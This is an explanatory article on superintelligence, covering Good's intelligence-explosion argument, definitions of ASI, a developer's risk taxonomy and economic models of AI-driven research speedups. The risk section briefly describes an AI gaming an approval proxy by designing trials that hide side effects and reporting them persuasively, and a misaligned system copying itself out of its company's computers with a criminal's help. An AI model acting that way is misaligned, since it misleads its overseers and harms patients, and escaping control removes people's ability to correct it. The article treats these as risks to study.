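# Superhuman AI in design, planning and action: the case for large gains and whether they can be had safely

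## What a system far more capable than any human would be

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one. Many of the largest AI organisations are working towards an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical human at most cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect a superintelligent system to do decades of science, engineering and planning in years, some expect it to cause a catastrophe, and others doubt that intelligence alone would change the world that fast, for better or worse.

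### Good's machine and its condition

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition later writers still quote. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

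Good said that conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers often cut the sentence short before these words, which makes the promise seem unconditional. The condition is also odder than it looks, because Good assumed people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, rather than work it out before switching it on. They would have to rely on its answer while they had no independent way of controlling it.

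Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had said that the important thing was instead to give machines the aim of serving human beings. He wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. A machine with the right aims might need little outside control. But a machine can be docile without having the right aims, and it will then serve whoever gives it orders, including someone with bad intentions.

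Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers. He thought international competition would leave countries unable to stop the machines from taking over. Good was wrong about the date. In a passage that the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he judged the machine more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

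### Better in what way, and better than whom

Good's definition doesn't say in what respect the machine would surpass people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, a doctoral thesis would take an afternoon.
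- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing group. It does best on work that divides into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people manage things that no chimpanzee could, however long it had.

The forms have different advantages on the same job. In the guide's example, one person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one person would. Large organisations also tend to move more slowly than the people in them. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so given enough time they can reach the same results, but the first years might look quite different depending on which came first.

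Sources differ a good deal on how far above people the system must stand. One popular scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares a system with people on depth and breadth. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the depth levels as competent, which means outperforming more than half of people, expert (more than 90%), virtuoso (more than 99%) and superhuman (everyone). Breadth is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. The same is true of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the scale that lists AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and general superintelligence as not yet achieved.

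*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a much stricter bar. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level, and compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) with organisations rather than individuals. The comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. For twenty thousand experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group across virtually all areas of human activity, and would finish perhaps at least ten times faster, in a year or less.

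The test needs a date because experts with unlimited access to future technology could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people. The breadth requirement rules out AlphaFold and AlphaGo, since neither program can work outside its own subject, while a large group of experts can move from proteins to bridges to tax law.

Genewein and colleagues treat the bar as a marker on a continuum. The underlying theoretical measure is the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Real systems are unlikely to improve evenly across tasks. The first AGI would already be superhuman at many things, since current models are, and a system at expert level in everything but no higher would arguably already be a weak kind of superintelligence. They also considered, but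 did not adopt, a stricter definition that counts a system as ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. A system that clears their bar would still face physical and logical limits, so it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

Other writers put more stress on quality. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, says superintelligence could do things that no person or group of people can, and likens dealing with it to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. This is a stronger claim than saying that a system could outpace a research field, because people already do the kind of work a field does.

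These differences matter most for safety plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. They see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level, but their plan covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Any argument that the plan would succeed therefore applies to a system much less capable than the one Genewein and colleagues describe.

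### Design, planning and action

"Intellectual tasks" covers at least three activities, and they differ in what a mistake costs. A new medicine passes through all of them.

Design produces a candidate. A system searches through possible molecules and returns one that should attach to the protein behind the disease, leave other proteins alone, survive the stomach and be cheap to make. AlphaFold helps at this stage, by predicting the shape of the protein that the molecule has to fit. The result is a description, and until somebody makes the compound no patient is better or worse off. If the design is bad, the usual cost is the test that exposes it. (A design for a poison is different, since the description alone is dangerous in the wrong hands.)

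Planning means ordering steps whose outcomes are uncertain. A planner has to decide which tests come first, how many volunteers to recruit, what result would justify going on, and what to do if the answer is unclear. These choices determine which errors are found. Suppose the medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the plan calls for a trial with 3,000 people taking it. The chance that the trial contains even one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. If it contains none and a million patients then take the medicine, about a hundred of them would suffer liver failure. A better planner who saw reason to look for liver damage could save those people without improving the medicine's design.

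Action changes the world. A laboratory makes the compound, a nurse gives the first dose, a company builds a factory and doctors begin to prescribe. Some of this is reversible, since the company can stop selling the medicine. But nobody can take back a dose, and if the medicine is an antibiotic, nobody can get rid of the resistant bacteria that spread after years of careless use.

Design, planning and action overlap in practice, because a planner often needs an experiment to reduce its uncertainty, and an experiment is an action. Still, it matters a great deal which of the three a machine carries out. When a system only designs a drug, chemists, regulators and doctors must each act before it reaches a patient, and any of them can refuse. An agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps in the world, could run the whole process. That would be faster partly because it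 leaves out those people, who might have caught an error.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. A system with enough knowledge of human proteins to design the medicine may also have the capability to design a molecule that blocks a protein people need to live. Whether it would supply the second design on request, or produce it without being asked, depends on its propensity.

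Capability and propensity call for different evidence. Shah and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities. If a system scores low enough, its developer can argue that it cannot cause severe harm and needs no special safeguards. This argument is sound only if the system was really trying or the testers drew out everything it could do. For propensity, they rely on training that rewards the intended behaviour. In case that training fails, they also plan to restrict and monitor the system, much as a company would an employee it did not trust.

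The first kind of argument, that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm, would not apply to a superintelligence, which by definition outperforms experts in virtually every field, presumably including the dangerous ones. The case for safety would have to rest on what the system tends to do, or on restraints that still hold against something more capable than the people who built them.

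Shah and colleagues sort the ways of going wrong by asking who, if anyone, is the adversary.

In an **accident**, which they call a mistake, the system causes harm without predicting that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In the case of the medicine, a system might recommend a standard dose to patients whose bodies cannot clear the drug. They think accidents are much less likely to cause severe harm, since ordinary testing and staged release help prevent it. They acknowledge that this is partly because they set the bar for "severe" very high.

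In **misuse**, the adversary is a person who directs the system to do harm, such as a hacker who uses it to attack critical infrastructure or someone who asks the drug-design system for a poison. Shah and colleagues count only harm that goes against the developer's wishes, which excludes harm planned by the developer itself or by a government that owns it. A broader definition that includes harm by anyone who directs the system is more useful when a single system could outperform whole research fields.

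In **misalignment**, the system itself pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. If a company scores its drug-planning system on approvals as a proxy for patients' health, the system might learn to design trials that are unlikely to reveal side effects and to report those trials persuasively. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment only if the system causes it knowingly, but they interpret "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias left by training. The worst case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system.

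These areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues also name a fourth area, structural risk, which covers harms that come from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The international competition that worried Good in 1998 is a structural risk.

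Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI also creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will do so for people with harmful aims too. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid increasing this risk, but that many current methods plausibly do increase it.

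### Two questions and the views that divide on them

Good's sentence and its condition raise the questions of whether the gains from such a system would be large and whether people could have them safely. Shah and colleagues expect AGI to bring transformative benefits and think that layered technical defences and effective governance can prevent severe harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues take to mean that its effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Keep the Future Human* proposes stopping short of AGI and superintelligence and instead building AI that people can reliably control.

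## The case that more intelligence would bring very large gains

The argument for very large gains rests on three premises.

1. Human ability is far from the highest possible, which leaves room for machines that do research much better than people.
2. People can copy a digital system, speed it up and train it on what its copies have learned, so the first good artificial researcher could soon become millions.
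3. Research effort limits progress in science and technology, so more effort would bring results sooner.

Together they imply that a machine able to do research as well as people would greatly speed up progress. In Good's intelligence explosion, such machines would also do AI research and so improve themselves. This strengthens the argument, but most of the estimates below don't depend on self-improvement.

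### Room above human ability

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a game against a team called "the World". Four world-class players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the game to show that one person's extra ability can outweigh a huge advantage in numbers. Yet two years earlier Kasparov had lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In chess, at least, neither the best individual nor a crowd of good players was close to the limit of possible skill.

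Predicting protein structure has more practical value. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories working at their current rate would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of its output. This somewhat overstates AlphaFold's advantage, because it mainly gives the final shape, while laboratory methods also show what else binds to the protein, which a drug designer needs to know. AlphaFold also learned from structures already worked out by experiment.

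With both games and proteins, it is fairly easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks that a program can mark, and that performance may level off where this isn't possible. The record of games and proteins is therefore weaker evidence of how well AI would do at tasks such as choosing which disease mechanism is worth ten years of study.

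The brain also seems poorly suited to research. Evolution shaped it for survival, and a person takes in very little data in a lifetime. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the best balance between computation and data is the same for brains as for AI systems, a brain would do best with roughly 10,000 times more data than it gets. Brains still learn far more efficiently than current language models, which need 100,000 times as much computation by MacAskill and Moorhouse's very rough estimate. This also supports the premise, because it shows that a much more efficient way of learning than theirs exists.

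Theorists use AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, as an upper limit on intelligence. As Genewein and colleagues informally explain, AIXI starts by considering every world that a computer program could simulate, each with its own rules and rewards. It gives simpler worlds more weight. A world whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight (1/2^10). After each observation, AIXI shifts weight towards the worlds that predicted it, then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward across all the worlds. It needs no separate drive to explore, since learning which world it is in brings higher rewards later.

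AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, which is the average over all those worlds, and the theory doesn't treat the human score as special. But AIXI is only an ideal, because no computer could carry out its calculations in full. Programs can approximate it and do better with more computing power, though the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain. So the theory shows that agents could score higher than people, but not what it would take to get there. Even AIXI has to learn about its world by observing it, and it makes mistakes along the way.

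### Copies, speed and shared experience

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve.

- **Input and output speed.** Current language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** With more computing power, a system can run each chain of thought faster or follow more of them at once.
- **Memory.** A system can hold far more in mind than a person can, and current ones have already memorised large parts of the internet.
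- **Independence from any one machine.** A system can move to a better computer, or spread itself over several.
- **Exact copying.** A copy includes everything the original has learned. Its owner can also pause it, restore it from a backup or start more copies when work piles up.
- **Sharing experience.** Copies can replay one another's records, and identical copies can directly exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings.

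Each human scientist takes about 25 years to raise and educate. An AI system that could do the same work would be very expensive to develop, but each further copy would cost only the computer it runs on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes the result in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as millions of copies of one system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million human researchers. A million copies at ten times human speed would therefore double the world's research effort, if each did the work as well as a typical researcher.

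The real gain would be smaller. A copy waiting for a chemical reaction gains nothing by thinking faster, and copies with the same training are likely to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues add that an agent can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of another agent's decisions, because the record may not show what caused what. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep general ideas partly because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that exchange data freely might never need to form such ideas.

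### How much more research would be enough

New ideas are getting harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Citing the same work, MacAskill and Moorhouse report that across the whole economy the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technological progress stayed at roughly the same rate. People have kept progress steady by adding researchers, and slowing population growth limits how long this can continue.

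Artificial researchers would be easier to add than human ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of *effective compute*, the available computing power with software improvements counted as if they were extra hardware. Each year, the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by about 2.5, and better algorithms let the same computing power do about 3 times as much. Multiplying these factors gives yearly growth of 11.25 times, which they round down to 10 because every factor is uncertain.

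At a growth rate of 11.25 times a year, an 18-fold increase takes about 1.2 years (ln 18 / ln 11.25). If AI systems could do the work of chip researchers, research effort would grow as much in that time as it did over about four decades with human researchers.

This calculation leaves out a lot. It starts when AI can already do the whole job, and before then, adding copies doesn't help with the parts they can't do. It also puts all the extra effective compute into running copies, but companies use much of it for training and experiments, and each copy of a better system may need more compute. It also omits laboratories and chip factories, which don't grow elevenfold a year.

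If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI system about fourfold a year, by Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate. The 18-fold increase would then take about two years. After ten years, an AI job that uses a billion dollars' worth of computing today would cost just under a thousand dollars. Today's abilities would become cheap even if the best systems never improved, though this wouldn't give anyone a superintelligence.

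MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and model the effect on technology as a whole. They argue that once AI systems contribute as much to research as people do, the following ten years would probably bring as much technological progress as a century at the present rate. To convey the pace, they imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten, with the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925, the Moon landing in mid-1929, and a Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours.

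Their model is a standard one from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, technology eventually grows 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, the economy would produce about three and a half times as much from the same inputs.

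To fit the century's progress into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. That takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as many researchers immediately, followed by growth of 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over ten years, research effort would have to increase by a factor of 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620.

In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own development, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That is about ten million-fold over the decade, and in the model it produces more than 300 years of progress. (They later give ten billion-fold for a conservative case, but fivefold growth comes to the smaller figure.)

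The surplus looks enormous, but its size depends heavily on the form of the equation. To allow for equipment and experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version that gives thinking 70% of the weight in research and physical inputs 30%. They then raise the requirement to a cautious 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. This version assumes that extra thinking can substitute for missing equipment without limit, which economists who stress bottlenecks would not accept.

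In a footnote, they consider a more pessimistic assumption, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell: each further batch of researchers adds less, because the remaining work has to be done in sequence. Ten million times as many researchers would then raise growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about thirteenfold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this assumption the case "no longer seems clear".

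They still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because they are averaging progress across fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly while drug trials remain slow. They may well be right about the average, but a patient whose treatment depends on those trials would still have to wait for them.

### Amodei's case for biology

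Biology is a harder test, because the speed of progress depends heavily on how quickly living cells and patients respond. Amodei nevertheless expects AI to deliver in 5 to 10 years the biological progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He runs a company that sells AI, and he acknowledges that such companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits, but his argument deserves attention because it begins with the obstacles.

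Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for weeks, direct laboratory robots or human assistants, and run in millions of copies. Each copy would fall short of the bar that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. But a million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a year, fifty times the 200,000 person-years in their test. It is unclear whether that much good work would add up to better work than any research field could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei uses the same definition for the level of AI at which he begins to worry about risks to civilisation.

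His estimate starts from the claim that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a lack of talent limits how often they are made. A small number of researchers make them, and often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and many began as small side projects with little funding. Since most don't depend on one another, a large number of gifted researchers could pursue many at once, and he guesses that the rate could rise at least tenfold.

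Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers who have made one great discovery also get better laboratories and more money, so their later successes don't prove that skill alone was scarce. Amodei's main example of delay is CRISPR, where 25 years passed between the discovery of the bacterial system and its use for editing genes. But in the 1980s biologists knew only of odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In the 2000s they established that the sequences belong to an immune system, partly through experiments that exposed bacteria to viruses. A smarter reader of the early papers might have guessed this sooner, but would still have needed those experiments to test the guess.

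Amodei accepts that experiments impose a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove, so he is very sceptical of getting a hundred years of progress in one year. Too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because many lines of work could run in parallel and their delays would overlap.

Clinical trials look like the hardest obstacle to overcome. He argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to show any effect, while a drug with a dramatic effect shows it quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. The statistics support his argument, since the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of its size, so a benefit three times as large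 needs about a ninth as many patients.

Smaller trials are less likely to reveal rare harms. Suppose the medicine that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 worked so well that 300 people, rather than 3,000, were enough to prove its benefit. The chance of seeing even one case in the trial would fall from about 26% to about 3%. Doctors could start using better drugs sooner, but somebody would still have to monitor large numbers of patients for a long time afterwards.

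Amodei's strongest argument is that most such obstacles would limit AI less over time. He lists five things that limit intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints that people impose, and physical law. He expects these to hold powerful AI back severely at first, but thinks that intelligence "increasingly routes around" all of them except physical law. Researchers might develop a cell culture that replaces an animal experiment, build a larger particle accelerator to collect missing data, or find trial designs that need fewer patients. Evidence that developing a drug takes ten years today therefore doesn't show that it would still take that long after a million capable researchers had worked on shortening the process.

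But the new routes also need testing. A cell culture can replace trials in patients only if it predicts what happens in patients, which researchers find out by comparing the two. Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei thinks powerful AI could double the human lifespan, but he admits that nobody might know it had succeeded within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, because the people who took the treatment would not have lived long enough.

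### When AI improves AI

In the conservative estimates, trends in hardware, spending and human-led research determine how quickly artificial researchers multiply. If those researchers also improve AI, the growth could feed itself. Ord sets out the usual model of this feedback:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the capability of AI, which most recent work measures as efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour AI produces per unit of computing power. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines the shape of the growth. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a finite date.

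The value of r comes from the same economics that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Improvement depends on the amount of research labour, raised to the power λ because researchers duplicate work, multiplied by A^(1−β), where β again measures how much harder ideas become to find. When AI does the research, the labour is computing power times efficiency, so it grows along with A and contributes another A^λ. With the amount of computing power held fixed, the exponents add up to

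r = 1 + λ − β

The 1 stands for exponential growth, which is how A would grow if the two effects cancelled out. Better AI supplies more research labour, which adds λ, while the growing difficulty of research subtracts β. So r exceeds 1 only when λ is larger than β.

With the economy-wide values of 0.75 and 2.4, r would be −0.65 and progress would soon become very slow. An explosion therefore requires AI software to be much easier to improve than technology in general, which it may be. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling the research effort more than doubled performance, and they think there is a roughly even chance that automated AI research would lead to accelerating progress. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this matters less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would soon limit what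 the better AI could do.

Ord objects to the equation's prediction that capability becomes infinite by a finite date. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain instantly began producing the next. But researchers or AI systems have to design a change, train a model with it and test the result before they can use the new model to design the next change. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can grow without limit by a finite date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before that date. However large the gain per cycle, the generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total length of all the cycles is finite.

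Suppose the first cycle takes two years and doubles the efficiency of AI, and each later cycle doubles it again in half the time of the one before. The cycles last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on, which adds up to 48 months, so efficiency becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose no cycle can take less than a month, because training and testing a model takes at least that long. Efficiency then doubles six times in four years, which makes it 64 times higher.

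But in this example efficiency then keeps doubling every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 in the following year, so much of the case survives the objection. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would start at the present, human-driven pace and speed up as AI took over more of the research and shortened the cycle. Once the cycle reached its minimum length, growth would settle at a much higher steady rate, and eventually it would level off. Even if AI only made AI research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of AI progress.

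The model also describes a narrower kind of progress than its name suggests, in which rising efficiency gets more research labour from the same computers. Ord calls this a labour explosion. AI might also use that labour to become more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not make current designs good at tasks whose answers are hard to score.

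The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind would last. Genewein and colleagues, citing his 2024 work, call sustained growth towards infinity a strong assumption. They add that natural systems usually reach limits long before then, so their growth follows an S-shaped curve. Ord points out that probably nobody in the field expects a real infinity. He argues that the model only has to describe part of the growth to be useful, and that even a short part could cover a very large rise in capability.

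That reply is sound as far as it goes, but people can still disagree about where the curve bends. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from the efficiency of the human brain that software could improve at least 100,000-fold. Their argument supports a high upper limit, but AI research might still stall far below it.

Past progress is also hard to interpret. Some papers claim that chess programs have improved only linearly. Ord replies that this is true of their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but that Elo is a logarithmic scale. The odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have therefore grown exponentially. Neither scale shows how much a given improvement would help someone look for a cancer drug.

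Ord doubts that early measurements could show whether an explosion was under way. Growth rates that rise from 10% a month to 20% and then 30% would look like the start of one, but they are also consistent with growth that never approaches infinity. Small errors in measuring r also make a large difference when r is close to 1. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report how long their improvement cycles take.

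## The case that the world, not intelligence, sets the pace

Some people who doubt that AI will transform science within a few years accept that a system could think as well and as fast as its makers hope. They point out that its designs would still need factories, trials and customers, and that its forecasts would still depend on facts nobody has collected. In their view, getting these would take longer than the thinking, and so would set the pace.

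### A ceiling on speed

Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend five of those years thinking, which includes reading, designing molecules and analysing results, and the other five waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still leave five years of waiting, so development would be only twice as fast.

More generally, let s be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let k be the number of times faster that AI makes the thinking. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) for the part AI doesn't touch, plus s/k for the thinking. The whole project speeds up by

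1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

However large k becomes, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.5, the limit is 2. If s is 0.8 and k is 100, the project goes 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 5. A tenfold speedup requires s to be at least 0.9. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a computer runs when only some of its parts get faster.

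Amodei predicts that AI will make biology advance ten times faster. Speeding up the thinking alone could achieve that only if thinking took up at least 90% of the time, but he expects AI to shorten the experiments too.

### Breadth matters more than brilliance

The economist Benjamin Jones develops a fuller version of this argument for research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides a field's work into tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how much progress a fixed budget buys. The answer depends on how many of the tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how much weakness at one task holds back the rest.

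A number called θ (theta) measures how strong these bottlenecks are. Take two equally important tasks with an output of 1 each, and raise one output to a million. If θ is 1, progress follows the ordinary average, which jumps to about 500,000. If θ is −1, progress follows the harmonic average, in which low values dominate, and progress doesn't quite double. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found negative values throughout, and about −1 in the typical field. But they inferred θ from differences between the people on research teams, and θ might be different for machines.

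About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive and θ were −1, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The simple formula gives a factor of 1.5, or 1/(1 − 1/3). The laboratory can then spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which speeds them up by another factor of 1.5. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because it can't replace a particle accelerator or a building, infinite intelligence would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

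The gains are much larger when AI takes over work that people do now. If infinitely productive machines did a quarter of people's research tasks, progress would be 4 times as fast, and if they did 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive too. Progress can't become 10 times as fast until AI does about half of the human tasks, however capable the AI is. To reach that speed, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as now if AI did 60% of the human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it did 80%.

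Half the tasks may look like an easier target than 90% of the time because Jones assumes that a laboratory can speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them. That is reasonable for growing cells, since twice as many technicians can grow about twice as many, but not for a five-year follow-up of patients, which no budget can shorten. The simple formula is the better guide for fields with many such waits. In pure mathematics or software design, thinking is nearly all of the work, and Jones accepts that a superintelligence could speed up progress there enormously.

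As evidence that bottlenecks are strong, he notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better than they used to. The example is persuasive about single tasks, but computers automated only a narrow part of economics, so it doesn't show what would happen with a machine that could also choose the questions and collect the data.

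Bottlenecks also add up across the economy, because slow fields hold back fast ones. Jones still allows for large gains from AI. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the present rate.

### Saturation in the whole economy

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings Institution working paper, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The physical part contains whatever changes the world directly, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence reduces waste in how these things are used, but once an excavator digs in the right place without wasted movement, a cleverer driver can't make it dig more.

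The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps less and less unless the other grows too. Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity at 0.6 and give physical production a weight of 20%. If the economy starts with equal amounts of both inputs, and AI then grows without limit while physical production stays fixed, output levels off at about 11 times its starting value.

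With an elasticity of 0.5, their production function is identical to the speed-up formula with s = 0.8, so the ceiling would be 5. With an elasticity of 0.9, which they also try, the ceiling would be in the millions. Output would still level off, but not within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

The height of the ceiling is a guess. Nobody has measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical production, so Kording and Marinescu took the figure of 0.6 from estimates for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They chose the 20% weight for illustration.

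Two findings suggest that returns to intelligence diminish. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak, although the price of computing was halving roughly every two years. The finding about computers is more useful. High earners span a tiny range of ability, and their pay also depends on luck and ambition, so differences among them show little about what a far more capable machine could do.

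### How close people are to the best possible

In the saturation model, intelligence can grow without limit. The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that it can. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. In posts from March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he called it a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where the gains become marginal once the ball is nearly round. Chollet accepts that clever people fall somewhat short of the bound and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

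He is right that an optimum exists. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, learns from as few observations on average as any agent could. But that doesn't show that people are close to the optimum, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that brains get far too little data suggests they aren't.

Even small improvements near the optimum can matter a great deal. If a plan has 1,000 steps and fails when any step fails, a planner who gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about once in 23,000 attempts. Improving to 99.9% per step would be only a slight smoothing of Chollet's ball, but the plan would then succeed 37% of the time.

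In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many forecasts contain "irreducible error" because chance affects the events themselves, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. They think people are already close to this limit in many areas. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, especially people who work in teams with simple tools. Machines could become far better than people at chess because it has no such randomness.

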